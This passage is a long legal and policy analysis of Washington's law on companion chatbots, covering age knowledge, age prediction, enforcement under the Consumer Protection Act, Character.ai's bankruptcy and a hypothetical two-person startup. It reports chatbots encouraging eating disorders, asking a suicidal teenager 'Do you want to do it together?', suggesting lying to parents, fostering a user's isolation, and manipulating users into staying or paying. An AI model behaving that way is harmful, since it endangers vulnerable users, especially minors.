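Tests with minors' accounts have been less controlled. In an October 2025 briefing, Ruckle cited Common Sense Media tests in which chatbots promoted eating disorders to teenage test accounts. One answered a prompt about suicide with "Do you want to do it together?" Ruckle also mentioned a chatbot that suggested how to lie to parents. The slides gave no rates, so these examples show that such replies occur but not how often.

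On August 18, 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens for every user it can identify as under 18. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), the chatbot is supposed to avoid romantic language and any suggestion that it has feelings. The restriction on suggesting feelings is broader than the Act's fourth example, which covers only emotions that a chatbot displays when the user wants to leave.

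Common Sense Media's testers used more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, which is the protection most relevant to the Act, but other protections failed, and some got worse after the launch.

In the most striking failure, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and talked for 15 minutes about cutting herself. Even an hour of such conversation on other accounts produced no alert. The Act doesn't require alerts, so this failure would not violate it. But the failure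 is a good reason for a court to ask for test results before accepting a company's list of safeguards as proof of reasonable measures.

### When does an operator "know"?

The House committee's January substitute defined "knows" broadly. The definition covered any information or inference the operator had about a user's age, including an age the user mentioned in a chat and an age the operator assigned for advertising. The substitute specified that operators did not have to collect new data. The version the House passed on February 17 did not define "knows", and neither does the Act.

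An operator could argue that this deletion shows legislators rejected the idea that inferences count as knowledge. A parent could answer that legislators simply left the word with its ordinary meaning, and that a company which labels a user "13 to 17" for advertisers knows the user is a minor.

Three days later, an official from the attorney general's office discussed the Senate version, which used the same words, with the House committee. According to Citizen Portal, the official said that the standard depended on whether the product was directed to children or on what the operator knows, for example from a user stating their age. These comments help show how the state might enforce the law, but they don't bind a court.

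An operator most clearly knows that a user is a minor when the user enters a birth date at sign-up that makes them, say, 14. But if a 14-year-old enters 1990 as their birth year, the operator can't learn from that entry that they are a minor.

It is less clear whether a company knows a user is a minor when the only evidence is a statement in a chat. If a user writes, "I'm in eighth grade and my teacher hates me," the company's software has processed the sentence, and the chatbot may adjust its reply to suit a child, but no employee has read it. BakerHostetler thinks a broad reading could cover ages that users mention in conversation, hints in a profile, and reports from other users, though it expects companies to argue for a narrower one. I think a court should be most willing to find knowledge when the product has used the information. For example, a company can hardly claim not to know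 a user's age if it stores "user is 13" in the chatbot's memory and uses that to personalize later conversations.

If age-prediction software estimates a 60% chance that a user is under 18, the operator suspects that the user is a minor but may not know it. The difference matters little if the company responds by turning on its protections for teenagers, but it matters more if the company uses the estimate to choose advertisements and leaves the adult chatbot running.

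### Does the law reward ignorance or encourage age checks?

An operator of a general-purpose chatbot has fewer duties to its users if it learns nothing about their ages than if it investigates. An "I am over 18" checkbox is easy to add and gives the operator some evidence that it didn't know a user was a minor. The Act doesn't mention deliberate ignorance, which courts in other areas of law sometimes treat as knowledge.

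The Reason Foundation expected the opposite, arguing that the extra duties push companies toward age verification. It said that vagueness about how to determine age would lead companies either to collect too much personal information or to restrict lawful services for everyone.

Both effects are possible, for different companies. A small app that stores little about its users has good reason not to ask their age. A large company has years of chats in which some users have mentioned school, and it can't be sure whether a court would find that it knew they were minors. Checking identification would give it a clearer defense. So the Reason Foundation's prediction is most plausible for companies like OpenAI, which had begun predicting users' ages before the Act passed.

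Tee Sannon, technology policy director at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington, also disliked the bill's approach. Sannon told Sundberg that legislators could explore "device-based protections" instead, and that some good protections should perhaps apply to everyone. For instance, a parent could set a child's age once on a phone, which would be less intrusive than showing identification to every app. Sundberg warned that adding explicit age verification would raise privacy concerns and could harm marginalized groups. People without a government ID are one example.

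The Act doesn't require age verification, and neither criticism shows that it does. How much privacy users lose depends on how companies respond to a word the Act doesn't define. Legislators could have reduced the uncertainty by keeping the January definition and its assurance that nobody had to collect more data.

### Age assurance at OpenAI and Character.ai

OpenAI began using age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses the person's stated age, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses the account. OpenAI says it chooses the safer experience when it isn't confident of a user's age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that the system may use the general topics a person discusses and can move an account into teen mode even if the person gave an adult's birth date.

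An adult whom the system misclassifies as a minor can take a live selfie or upload a government ID through an outside company, Persona. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a birth date or an age estimate. That limits the privacy risk, but the adult still has to trust Persona with the selfie or ID.

OpenAI acknowledges that the system is imperfect but gives no error rate in either document. The only figure comes from The Wall Street Journal, which, according to The Decoder, reported that the system had classified minors as adults in about 12% of cases. Sherwood News repeats this figure but does not independently confirm it. At that rate, the system would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million minors who, according to The Decoder, use ChatGPT each week. The 12% figure dates from a dispute over a planned erotic content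 mode, which OpenAI postponed, and the system may have improved since.

ChatGPT's age detection also mistakes adults for minors often enough to draw complaints. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in teen mode who resented having to give more personal details to get out. OpenAI could catch more minors by flagging users on weaker evidence, but that would also flag more adults, and even a small error rate would affect many of them. If ChatGPT had 700 million adult users and wrongly flagged 2%, 14 million adults would be put in teen mode.

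When Character.ai announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors in October 2025, it said it would combine its own age model with outside tools, including Persona, but it did not give an error rate. If a teenager gets past those checks, Character.ai doesn't know the user is a minor, and the teenager uses the adult product under the adult rules.

### Should the ban on manipulation cover adults?

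In February testimony published by The Nexus of Privacy, Pincus praised legislators for avoiding age verification. He argued that a ban covering all users would protect minors in every case, without operators having to know anyone's age. This is his best argument, and the 12% figure strengthens it.

He also argued that many adults are vulnerable, including older people and people with mental illness. William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the House committee that his team had found severe harms among adults in chat logs and other cases. The Harvard-led experiments tested only adults, so they support the concern about adults more directly than they support the Act as written.

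Only one of the two individual cases Pincus cited closely matches a banned technique. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT told a 56-year-old man with paranoid delusions that he could trust nobody else, and he killed his mother and himself. That allegation fits the fifth technique, promoting isolation and exclusive reliance. In the other case, ChatGPT allegedly encouraged a 23-year-old graduate to kill himself. The Act already requires reasonable measures against such content for users of every age, so that case is not a reason to extend the ban on manipulative techniques.

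Pincus thought legislators could simply move the whole list into a section that applied to all users. But that would also restrict romantic companions for adults, many of whom knowingly choose them. De Freitas and colleagues note that Replika users reported something like grief when the company removed erotic role-play. OpenAI says that identifying teenagers lets it "treat adults like adults", which is a reasonable principle even though it suits the company's business. An adult can decide to have a pretend girlfriend, and the state would need better evidence of harm than it has now to forbid it.

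The case for a ban that also covers adults is much stronger for some of the other techniques. Few adults would ask for a chatbot that makes them feel guilty for logging off, turns them against their friends, or begs for money to keep the relationship going. Legislators could ban those techniques for everyone without requiring age checks, though the rule on romance would still depend on knowing who is a minor.

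## Who can enforce the law, and what could they win?

The attorney general can enforce the Act, and so can anyone who loses money or property because of a violation. But Washington courts don't count physical injury, grief or death as losses of that kind. Parents whose child died after using a chatbot would have to seek compensation for the death outside the Act, through an older kind of claim such as negligence or product liability.

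### What a private plaintiff must prove

The Act has no penalties or damages of its own. Section 6 makes every violation an unfair or deceptive act under the Consumer Protection Act (CPA), which determines who can sue and for what. When the legislature passed the CPA in 1961, only the attorney general could sue under it. The legislature added private lawsuits in 1970, according to the Washington Supreme Court's *Montes v. SPARC Group* (2026).

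A private plaintiff has to prove five things, known as the Hangman Ridge test after a 1986 case between a training stable and a title insurer. The Act settles the first three for anyone who can show a violation:

| The plaintiff must show | Under the Act |
|---|---|
| An unfair or deceptive act or practice | Any violation counts |
| That it occurred in trade or commerce | Section 6 declares this |
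| That it affects the public interest | Section 6 declares this |
| Injury to the plaintiff's business or property | The plaintiff must prove it |
| That the violation caused the injury | The plaintiff must prove it |

The Act makes it easier to sue over a chatbot that begged a teenager not to log off. The plaintiff has to show only that the operator didn't take reasonable measures against such begging, and doesn't first have to persuade a judge that it is "unfair", as they would without the Act.

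But the last two requirements rule out many people. A user who never sees the "not human" notice, and loses nothing as a result, has no claim. OPB was therefore wrong to report that "anyone can sue if they feel a company isn't compliant".

### What could a $120 subscriber recover?

The remedies are in Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.86.090*, a section of the state's code. An injured person can ask for an injunction against further violations, actual damages, and the costs of the suit, including a reasonable attorney's fee. The judge may also increase the damages to as much as three times the actual loss, but the increased award can't exceed $25,000. (It isn't clear from the wording whether that cap applies to the whole award or only to the added part.)

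Suppose a woman pays $120 for a year of a companion app that advertises a crisis protocol but doesn't have one. If a court finds that the service was worthless to her without the protocol, her actual damages are $120, and she can recover at most $360 plus fees. If the court finds that the app was still worth $80, her actual damages are $40, and she can recover at most $120 plus fees.

Fisher Phillips tells businesses that violators face "statutory damages", which usually means a fixed sum that a plaintiff can collect without proving the size of the loss. The CPA sets no such sum for private plaintiffs, although Oregon's chatbot law does.

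For a company, the lawyers' fees are a bigger risk than the $360. Beresford Law's *Damages And Attorney's Fees Under The Washington Consumer Protection Act* describes a 2006 case in which a consumer proved a loss of $4.27 and the court awarded more than $90,000 in fees. The fee provision covers injured people who sue, but not companies that defend themselves successfully. In a class action by 10,000 subscribers who had each lost $120, damages would be $1.2 million before any tripling.

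### When is a disappointed customer injured?

The $120 example assumes the subscriber got less than she paid for. The Washington Supreme Court made that assumption much more important on April 2, 2026, nine days after Ferguson signed the Act.

Shawnna Montes bought leggings for $6 from a website that showed a regular price of $12.50. According to her complaint, the store had charged $12.50 on only one day in the previous six months, and she would not have bought the leggings had she known. The Washington Supreme Court held that, even if this was true, she had no injury to her business or property, because she got the leggings she wanted and didn't claim they were worth less than $6. The court said a buyer does have such an injury if the product is objectively different from what the seller advertised, or less valuable.

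Under this rule, an adult who pays for a chatbot, enjoys it, and later learns that it lacked the three-hour reminders probably has no claim. The woman whose app lacked a crisis protocol has a much stronger claim, because the operator had advertised one.

The decision also complicates claims over the one manipulative technique that directly involves money. Suppose a chatbot tells a 15-year-old that it will have to forget him unless he buys Premium, and he pays $10. If the threat was false, he can argue that he didn't get what he was promised. If Premium does preserve the chatbot's memory, the operator can reply that he got what he paid for. The majority quoted a federal judge's remark that manipulating someone into a purchase doesn't necessarily cause economic harm. Chief Justice Stephens, dissenting, would have treated the wrongly induced payment as an injury in itself, and on that view the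 boy would have a claim either way.

He might still win under the majority's rule. The court limited part of its reasoning to "fungible" (interchangeable) goods, and a chatbot that a teenager has confided in for months is hardly interchangeable with another. No Washington court has yet had to decide what a subscription to such a chatbot is worth.

People who use free versions have no purchase price to recover, but they may have other losses. The plaintiffs' law firm Stritmatter points out that a person can have a CPA claim without having paid the company, for example after spending money to investigate a deception. Users who lost only time would struggle to show an economic loss.

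### Can parents recover for an injury or a death?

They almost certainly can't do so through the CPA. The leading case is the Washington Supreme Court's *Ambach v. French* (2009). Teresa Ambach had shoulder surgery, developed a bone infection and needed further operations. She sued the surgeon for negligence and under the CPA, arguing that the extra cost of surgery over more conservative treatment was an economic loss. The court rejected the CPA claim because the expense was inseparable from her physical injury.

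The Washington Supreme Court drew on earlier decisions that had refused CPA damages for pain and suffering, medical bills and lost wages. In one, a woman who broke her ankle in defective softball shoes could not recover her hospital costs. The court did not want people to use the CPA to get personal injury compensation indirectly. *Montes* confirmed that CPA damages don't cover mental distress either, and the dissent agreed on that point.

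Two later cases help plaintiffs, but only a little. In *Williams v. Lifestyle Lift* (2013), a patient said a clinic had deceptively sold her a facelift as a milder procedure. The state Court of Appeals held that a jury could treat the price as a consumer injury even though she also claimed that the facelift had hurt her. In *Peoples v. USAA* (2019), the state Supreme Court let policyholders sue insurers that had wrongly refused to pay their medical bills. Federal courts had been using *Ambach* to reject such claims, according to Lewis Brisbois' *Washington Supreme Court Expands Scope of Consumer Protection Act*. In both cases the plaintiffs could recover because they had paid for something and not received it.

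Applied to chatbots, the cases suggest these results:

| Loss | Recoverable under the CPA? |
|---|---|
| Price of a subscription that lacked an advertised safeguard | Probably |
| Price of a subscription that worked as advertised | Probably not |
| Hospital or therapy bills after self-harm | No |
| A parent's grief or a child's distress | No |
| A child's death | No |

A parent who paid for the child's subscription might therefore get the price back, possibly tripled. Even that is uncertain, because the court in *Ambach* rejected a patient's claim for the price of surgery that had also injured her. The parent's best response is that operators advertise chatbots to the public, as the clinic in *Williams* advertised its facelifts, whereas the patient in *Ambach* didn't claim that her surgeon had advertised shoulder operations.

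The CPA also lets local governments sue. A school district that hired counselors for pupils who had become dependent on chatbots might sue, but it would run into a similar problem. *Ambach* cites a failed suit against tobacco companies by public hospital districts, whose costs all stemmed from smokers' personal injuries. A rival chatbot company could have a simpler claim than the parent or the school district because lost customers and goodwill are business injuries, but it would have to prove that the violation caused them.

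### What this means for the industry and for parents

The CPA gives little basis for Amy Harris's fear of "sweeping liability." Claims over suicides have the most complicated causes and the largest damages, and the CPA doesn't compensate for them. Families can already bring such claims under other laws, as the Garcia and Raine families did, and the Act neither creates nor blocks those claims.

The law may make negligence suits easier to win. In Washington, a jury in a negligence case may treat the breach of a statute as evidence of negligence. A family suing over a death could point to a missing crisis protocol and argue that the legislature had decided what a careful operator should do. The family would still have to prove that the failure contributed to the death.

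The Act only partly fulfills the sponsors' hope that parents could sue. A parent with a small economic loss can ask for an injunction, which could force an operator to fix its product for every child in the state. The parent's lawyer could also demand internal documents during the case. Both powers are useful, but the Act would not compensate a parent for the death of a child.

### Wellman's bill on liability for suicide

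Another bill from Senator Wellman would have gone much further. Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5870* (2025), which she prefiled with nine cosponsors on December 11, dealt with civil liability for suicides linked to AI. Anyone who suffered "injury in fact" from a violation of its chatbot rules could have recovered actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater, without having to show injury to business or property. The bill also would have barred companies from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

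Its most important section would have changed Washington's law on wrongful death. A family would have had initial proof that the owner of an AI system wrongfully caused a death, which the owner would then have to rebut, if four things were true:

1. The person died by suicide.
2. The person had entered something related to suicide into the system.
3. The system had caused or aided the suicide by giving instructions, encouraging an attempt, or failing to refer the person to the 988 hotline.
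4. The owner knew or should have known that the system could do this.

Harris's warning would have been a much fairer criticism of this bill. Failing to refer the person to 988 could satisfy the third condition, and even a good detector misses some users at risk. In a case like Adam Raine's, where OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly directed the user to seek help, the family would probably have had to base their claim on the chatbot's instructions or encouragement.

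The bill went to the Senate Committee on Environment, Energy and Technology on January 12, and FastDemocracy's *SB 5870* lists no votes on it. The committee's chair, Senator Shewmake, cosponsored the bill, so opposition from the chair is unlikely to be why it stalled. BillTrack50's *WA SB5870* lists it as dead on March 12, when the session ended. The governor's bill was less ambitious and had his support, which probably made it easier to pass.

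### What the attorney general can seek

The attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured or that the violation caused a loss. That makes the state the obvious enforcer when an operator omits a notice or publishes no crisis protocol, since few users could show that either failure cost them money.

Under *RCW 19.86.140*, the state can seek a civil penalty of up to $7,500 for each violation. An extra $5,000 applies to unlawful practices that target or affect people because of characteristics such as age, which could well include manipulating minors. A company that breaks an injunction faces a penalty of up to $125,000. Under *Chapter 19.86 RCW*, the attorney general can also demand documents and testimony and ask a court to restore property to consumers.

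The total penalty could be much larger, depending on what a court counts as one violation. If an operator failed to give the hourly notice to 1,000 minors and the court counted one violation per child, the maximum would be $7.5 million, or $12.5 million if the extra $5,000 applied each time. Counting every missed notice would raise the maximum much further. A court that treated the failure as a single faulty practice might impose only $7,500. Claims for civil penalties have no time limit, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report* on the 2021 law that set the amounts per violation.

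No agency can write rules under the Act, so any guidance from the attorney general's office on the Act's vague terms would show only how the state intends to enforce the law. The CPA directs judges to consider federal court decisions and Federal Trade Commission orders on similar matters. Those could help judges interpret phrases such as "clear and conspicuous", which the commission has long applied to advertising.

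### The dispute over private lawsuits

Most of the testimony against the bills was about private lawsuits, GovTech reported, and some witnesses wanted only the attorney general to enforce the law. The technology industry's argument was strongest where the rules were vague. CCIA told the Senate committee that protecting themselves from frivolous suits would be a heavy burden for developers, and that the legal risk might lead them to keep chatbots out of Washington or away from minors. It expected smaller companies to suffer most.

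Some of that criticism applies equally to state enforcement. In its letter, CCIA objected to civil penalties based on ambiguous standards, which only the state can seek. Limiting enforcement to the attorney general would have left those penalties in place and removed a private claim that is often worth a few hundred dollars before fees.

Representative Barnard offered the House committee that compromise on January 23, in an amendment that would have let only the attorney general sue. Barnard said it would keep many low-merit cases out of the courts while still holding companies accountable, according to Citizen Portal. The committee rejected it by voice vote. Pincus had urged members to reject it, partly because the attorney general's office was short of money. He thought unscrupulous companies would ignore the law if they expected to get away with it.

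The sponsors made a similar argument. According to GovTech, Wellman believes parents should be able to act even when a case isn't serious enough for the attorney general to litigate. Representative Callan said the attorney general's office has a higher barrier to stepping in than an individual does. Nick Fielden, an analyst in that office, told senators that people should be able to protect their rights in court without waiting for the state.

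Callan was right about which cases the attorney general's office is likely to choose, but in court the state, unlike a private plaintiff, doesn't have to prove injury. At the February hearing, Alice Palasari of the attorney general's office said that it enforces the CPA only in cases that are in the public interest, according to Citizen Portal. One family's dispute over a subscription might not qualify. Wellman's argument is therefore strongest for small economic losses, the cases *Montes* leaves open.

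By then some of the industry had softened its position. Rose Feliciano of TechNet, a trade group, said at the same hearing that the group would not oppose the bill, though its members were still concerned about private lawsuits.

After the bill passed, the Washington Liability Reform Coalition made the last attempt to change the enforcement rules by asking Ferguson to veto part of it, according to Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026). The coalition argued that letting private lawsuits define the standards, instead of agency rules or coordinated enforcement, could create uncertainty for companies trying in good faith to comply. That worry is reasonable, since judges could disagree about what counts as "reasonable measures".

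Vetoing the section that allows private suits would have been a poor remedy, because the same section lets the attorney general enforce the Act. Removing it would have left the Act with no stated means of enforcement. Governor Ferguson signed the bill unchanged.

The industry's best remaining argument is that a company may settle a weak case because defending it would cost more. The CPA's one-sided fee rule adds to the pressure to settle. *Montes* reduces that pressure somewhat, because the federal trial judge dismissed the case before trial and the Supreme Court's answer supports that result. A company facing a plaintiff with no economic loss can ask for the same early dismissal.

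### What Character.ai's bankruptcy shows

Character.ai's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. On October 14, a coalition of states filed a notice in the case and called for protections for children and consumers in any sale of the business. Washington's attorney general, Nick Brown, was part of the coalition, according to his office's *AG Brown seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*.

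Brown didn't need the Act to do this. The CPA already prohibits unfair and deceptive practices in general, and states can take part in a bankruptcy that affects their residents. But the filing had limited force. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the states used it to tell the court about "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" and to reserve their right to object later, but that it wasn't a lawsuit or a formal objection to a sale.

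They used that right in November, when the company planned to auction its assets. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) lists private conversations, AI models and training data among those assets. Jones wanted the judge to pause the sale until the court knew how the company had built the models and whether it had any right to the data it had used. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that attorneys general from 41 states, including Washington, and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data.

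Character.AI's auction, scheduled for December 1, included chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only disclosed bidder was created a day before the company picked it. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer.

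The Act would not have prevented such a sale even if it had been in force, because it has no rule about what an operator may do with users' conversations. At the February hearing, Pincus suggested clarifying that the state's health privacy law, the My Health My Data Act, could protect chatbot conversations about mental health, but the enacted text does not include this clarification. According to Constantin's headline, the company had promised never to sell the data. That gives the states a better argument, because breaking a promise to customers can be deceptive under ordinary consumer law.

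Insolvency also limits what anyone can collect. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most private lawsuits against a company. A state can generally keep enforcing its consumer laws, but it can't collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy. A subscriber with a $360 award would usually have to wait with other creditors for a share of whatever is left after secured lenders are paid, and the state might recover little of a large penalty.

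An injunction is more useful against a company that is still running its chatbot, because it can change how the product behaves even if the company can't pay damages. Bankruptcy courts often let a buyer take a company's assets free of its old debts, but a buyer that offers the chatbot in Washington after January 1, 2027 will itself have to comply with the Act.

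## What does the law ask of a small developer?

The Act gives a two-person startup the same duties as OpenAI. Most of these duties are not hard to program, and a startup that rents its language model may get some of the safeguards with it. It is harder for two people with no lawyer or safety team to know whether their measures are "reasonable".

### Who argued for small developers?

Press reports and published testimony from January 2026 do not name any small developer who opposed the bill. Some may have signed in against it or spoken without being quoted, but the objections on record come from trade associations. CCIA told the Senate committee that the risk of enforcement could deter companies from offering chatbots in Washington, and that this "would disproportionately impact smaller companies and emerging technologies". Its letter gives no example of such a company and no estimate of compliance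 costs.

OPB reported that CCIA's members include Google, Meta and Amazon. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes technology companies' efforts to exempt some of their key products from state chatbot rules. The association is therefore an odd spokesman for startups, some of which compete with its members. Its argument could still be right, because startups can't spread the cost of a lawyer over millions of users as large companies can.

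CCIA (2026) criticized another AI bill that winter, SB 6284, because it would have required impact assessments. CCIA considered these incompatible with frequently updated software and especially burdensome for startups. The Act requires no impact assessments, so that objection doesn't apply to it.

Jon Pincus wrote as a software developer, but he wanted a stricter law. In his February testimony, published by The Nexus of Privacy, he agreed with another witness that clear rules about what is allowed are extremely useful. Clarity is a fair test of the Act for small companies, since vague rules are hardest on people who can't afford advice about them.

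### Should small companies have been exempt?

The Act has no threshold based on users or revenue, though legislators included such thresholds in other AI bills. HB 1170, the bill on AI-generated media, applied to generative AI companies with over one million users, according to Washington State Standard's *How Washington state lawmakers want to regulate AI*. HB 2157, the failed bill on algorithmic discrimination, covered businesses with more than $100,000 in annual revenue. A companion app that charges $120 a year would exceed that with 834 subscribers.

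The case for a threshold is that much of the work is the same however many users a company has. Suppose, for illustration, that reading the law, writing the code and testing it takes one person eight weeks. That is about 8% of a year's work for a two-person company but a negligible share for a company with 5,000 employees. Those weeks also leave a startup less time to improve its product, which helps the large companies it competes with.

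The argument against exempting small developers is that a chatbot with few users can harm a child just as badly as a popular one. Laura Marquez Garrett, the attorney for families, told senators that the problem was "not just one or two apps" but a whole type of product, Sundberg reported. A threshold of one million users would exempt an app with 900,000. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, about 1,350 of those users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Small companies are also more likely to sell a dedicated companion than a general assistant, and the companion apps that Liao and colleagues tested gave far fewer crisis referrals than general chatbots did.

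The case against exempting small companies is stronger for the crisis protocol and the rules on minors, because those duties protect individual users, who often don't know how large the company is. HB 1170 differs because it requires companies to provide a detection tool, which matters most for products that produce a lot of content. Legislators could have exempted small companies from publishing the yearly referral count, since a count from an app with 500 users reveals very little, but the exemption would have saved those companies little work.

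### A two-person company

Suppose the startup behind Luna, the hypothetical companion app built on a large AI lab's model, consists of two founders who market it to adults and have 2,000 users. Luna remembers its users, so the Act covers it, and the founders (but probably not the lab) are its operator.

| Duty | What the rented model may provide | What the founders must have ready by January 1, 2027 |
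|---|---|---|
| "Not human" notice | Nothing dependable | A notice at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours |
| No claims to be human | Training to admit to being an AI | Instructions for Luna's character that don't undo that training |
| Detection of suicidal talk, self-harm and eating disorders | Recognition of blunt statements | A detection method that also works on indirect ones |
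| Crisis referral | Advice to seek help, often with a hotline | A referral to a hotline or text line whenever the app detects a risk |
| No encouragement of self-harm or instructions for it | Refusals | Reasonable measures to keep those refusals working in Luna's character |
| Rules for known minors | Some limits on sexual content | A way to close the account or apply the minors' rules |
| Publication | Nothing | The protocol, safeguards and last year's referral count, on the website and in the app |

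The app should display the notice because the model generally has no reliable record of when it last appeared. The founders could show it to every user every hour, which would satisfy the schedules for both adults and minors, so they would not need to know anyone's age to meet this duty.

The crisis protocol takes more thought. The models that Nepal and colleagues tested nearly always recommended outside help in their first reply. The founders rent similar models but add a character, a memory and hidden instructions. Any of these could weaken the model's safeguards, so the founders need to test Luna itself.

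A small developer that uses a model from OpenAI or a similar company can't assume it gets every protection the company has built for its own users. More than 170 mental health professionals helped OpenAI improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, according to GovTech. Some of that work may carry over to the models OpenAI sells to developers, but protections built into the ChatGPT app would not.

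A separate detector would meet several duties at once. It would check each message, and when it flagged one, the app would show a fixed message with the 988 number and add one to a count of referrals. Without this system, the founders would have to search old conversations to find out how many referrals Luna had made.

If 1.5% of Luna's users were at risk in a given week, a detector as accurate as the one in the million-user example would flag about 47 people, 27 of them correctly. At five minutes per person, one founder could review all 47 in about four hours. A small company could therefore manage human review, though the Act doesn't require it and the founders might reasonably spend that time improving detection instead.

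The running total of crisis referrals should not include names. Pincus pointed out that Washington's My Health My Data Act already covers information that identifies a person's mental health status, and a list of users who received crisis referrals would almost certainly qualify. The chatbot law requires only the number, so the founders can publish it without keeping such a list.

Some of the eight manipulative techniques don't involve the model. The founders wrote a phone notification that reads "Luna misses you," which prompts the user to return for companionship, and a payment screen that warns users they will lose Luna if they don't upgrade. A filter from the model's supplier wouldn't catch either one, but the founders can delete both in an afternoon, for adults as well as minors.

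If Luna is a romantic companion and the founders know a user is 13, the simplest response is to close the account. A version for minors would need different instructions and separate tests. The founders should at least make sure that the adult version doesn't keep running after Luna's memory has stored "user is 13".

The Act doesn't require an audit, a license or internal records beyond what the founders need for the published protocol and count. The founders should still keep dated test results and copies of Luna's instructions, because these would be their best evidence that they took reasonable measures. They should also repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model, because newer versions don't always recommend help more persistently, and an update the founders didn't choose could make Luna less safe.

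Free summaries of the law can mislead founders who don't have a lawyer. The Washington State Legislature's text restricts only encouragement of suicide, self-harm and eating disorders and instructions for them, but Fisher Phillips tells businesses that the law prohibits companion chatbots from discussing these subjects. A founder who followed that summary might make Luna refuse to talk about suicide at all, which would be a poor way to treat someone who had just confided in it.

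### Which objections did legislators meet?

The "reasonable measures" wording probably helps small developers more than any other amendment. In January the bill simply required operators to "prohibit the use of manipulative engagement techniques", as Pincus quoted it. Luna's founders couldn't have guaranteed that, because they can't retrain the model they rent, but they can write careful instructions, test them and fix the failures they find.

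The wording may also partly substitute for a size threshold. A judge could decide that a measure reasonable for OpenAI, such as a large clinical team, is too much to expect of a two-person company. But the Act doesn't direct judges to consider a company's size, and a plaintiff could argue that anyone who can't afford to run a companion safely shouldn't sell one.

CCIA had also objected that the notice depended on what a "reasonable person" would think. Legislators removed that test by requiring the notice every time, which is stricter but much easier for a small company to follow. CCIA also complained that the list of manipulative techniques was open-ended, and legislators only partly addressed this by adding examples. They did not change the enforcement section, which CCIA thought would frighten small companies most.

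The Reason Foundation proposed an affirmative defense, which an operator would have to prove, but legislators did not add it. It would have protected operators who took reasonable steps to disclose that the chatbot was AI, stop it from claiming to be human, and refer suicidal users to help.

The defense would not have helped with the terms that the foundation considered vaguest, because the foundation's own draft of it excluded the rules on suggestive dialogue and manipulative techniques. The defense would have been more useful for technical faults. The duty to give the notice has no "reasonable measures" qualification, so if a bug hides Luna's notice for a weekend, the founders have broken the law however careful they were. The attorney general could then sue, though few users could.

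A right to cure, which gives companies time to correct a violation before facing a penalty, would also have helped with such bugs. Sundberg reported that industry critics saw this as a way for companies to avoid accountability, and that it would raise the attorney general's costs. Those are good objections to a cure period for manipulation or a missing crisis protocol, but they are much weaker for a small company's first missed notice. A narrow cure period would have been a better concession than exempting small companies altogether.

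### Would small developers leave the state or bar minors?

California's law has applied since January 2026 and offers a check on CCIA's prediction. Its definition of an operator, as the California State Assembly summarizes it, also has no minimum size. CCIA wrote its letter three weeks after the law took effect, and the Reason Foundation sent its comment five weeks later. Neither named a company that had left California. This is weak evidence that companies stayed, because both wrote early and a small app can block a state without announcing it.

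Character.ai is the best-known case of a company restricting access, but it is weak evidence about small developers or California's law. According to Axios, the company decided to block minors across the United States before that law took effect. It may have been preparing for the law, but it also faced lawsuits. It later went bankrupt, but because it had other problems, the bankruptcy isn't evidence that chatbot laws drive companies out of business.

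Withdrawing only from Washington would also help a small developer less than it once would have, because other states now have similar laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with such laws, nine of which take effect in 2027. About 30% of Americans live in those states, so a startup that wanted to avoid all such laws would have to give up that share of its possible American customers and watch for new laws elsewhere.

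Those customers are covered by twelve sets of rules, which is a better argument for small developers than anything specific to Washington. Tobey and colleagues found that the laws differ significantly in which products they cover and what they require. Aodhan Downey of CCIA told OPB that complying with one state's law could make a company violate another's, though the report gives no example. A startup can often avoid that problem by following the strictest rule everywhere, as with Luna's hourly notice, but it still has to read all twelve laws.

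A small developer is more likely to bar minors than to leave the market. Barring them can take little work in Washington, because an operator has no duty to look for minors whose age it doesn't know. It is also a good result for an adult romance app. CCIA's worry about losing beneficial services makes more sense for a small app that helps anxious teenagers practice conversation. Its makers can't bar minors without giving up their customers, so they would have to comply or close.

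California has since made this choice harder. A law signed in September 2026 requires operators to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Operators of companion chatbots available to children must also document risk assessments and publish a child safety policy (Ashurst Perkins Coie, *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*). A startup that wanted to avoid the heaviest rules would therefore have more reason to leave California than Washington.

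Luna's founders are more likely to use outside tools for what they can't build themselves. They could pay a company to check ages, as OpenAI and Character.ai do, and test Luna with VERA-MH, the open-source suicide-safety test. But the founders would still hold the legal duty. If another company's detector misses a suicidal user, they will still have to show that relying on it was reasonable.

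## How does Washington's law differ from those of other states?

Washington's rules on how a chatbot must behave are stricter than California's original rules, but an injured user can recover less money in Washington. Since Ferguson signed the Act, California and New York have passed tougher rules for minors, and both expect companies to find out which users are minors.

### What Washington took from California

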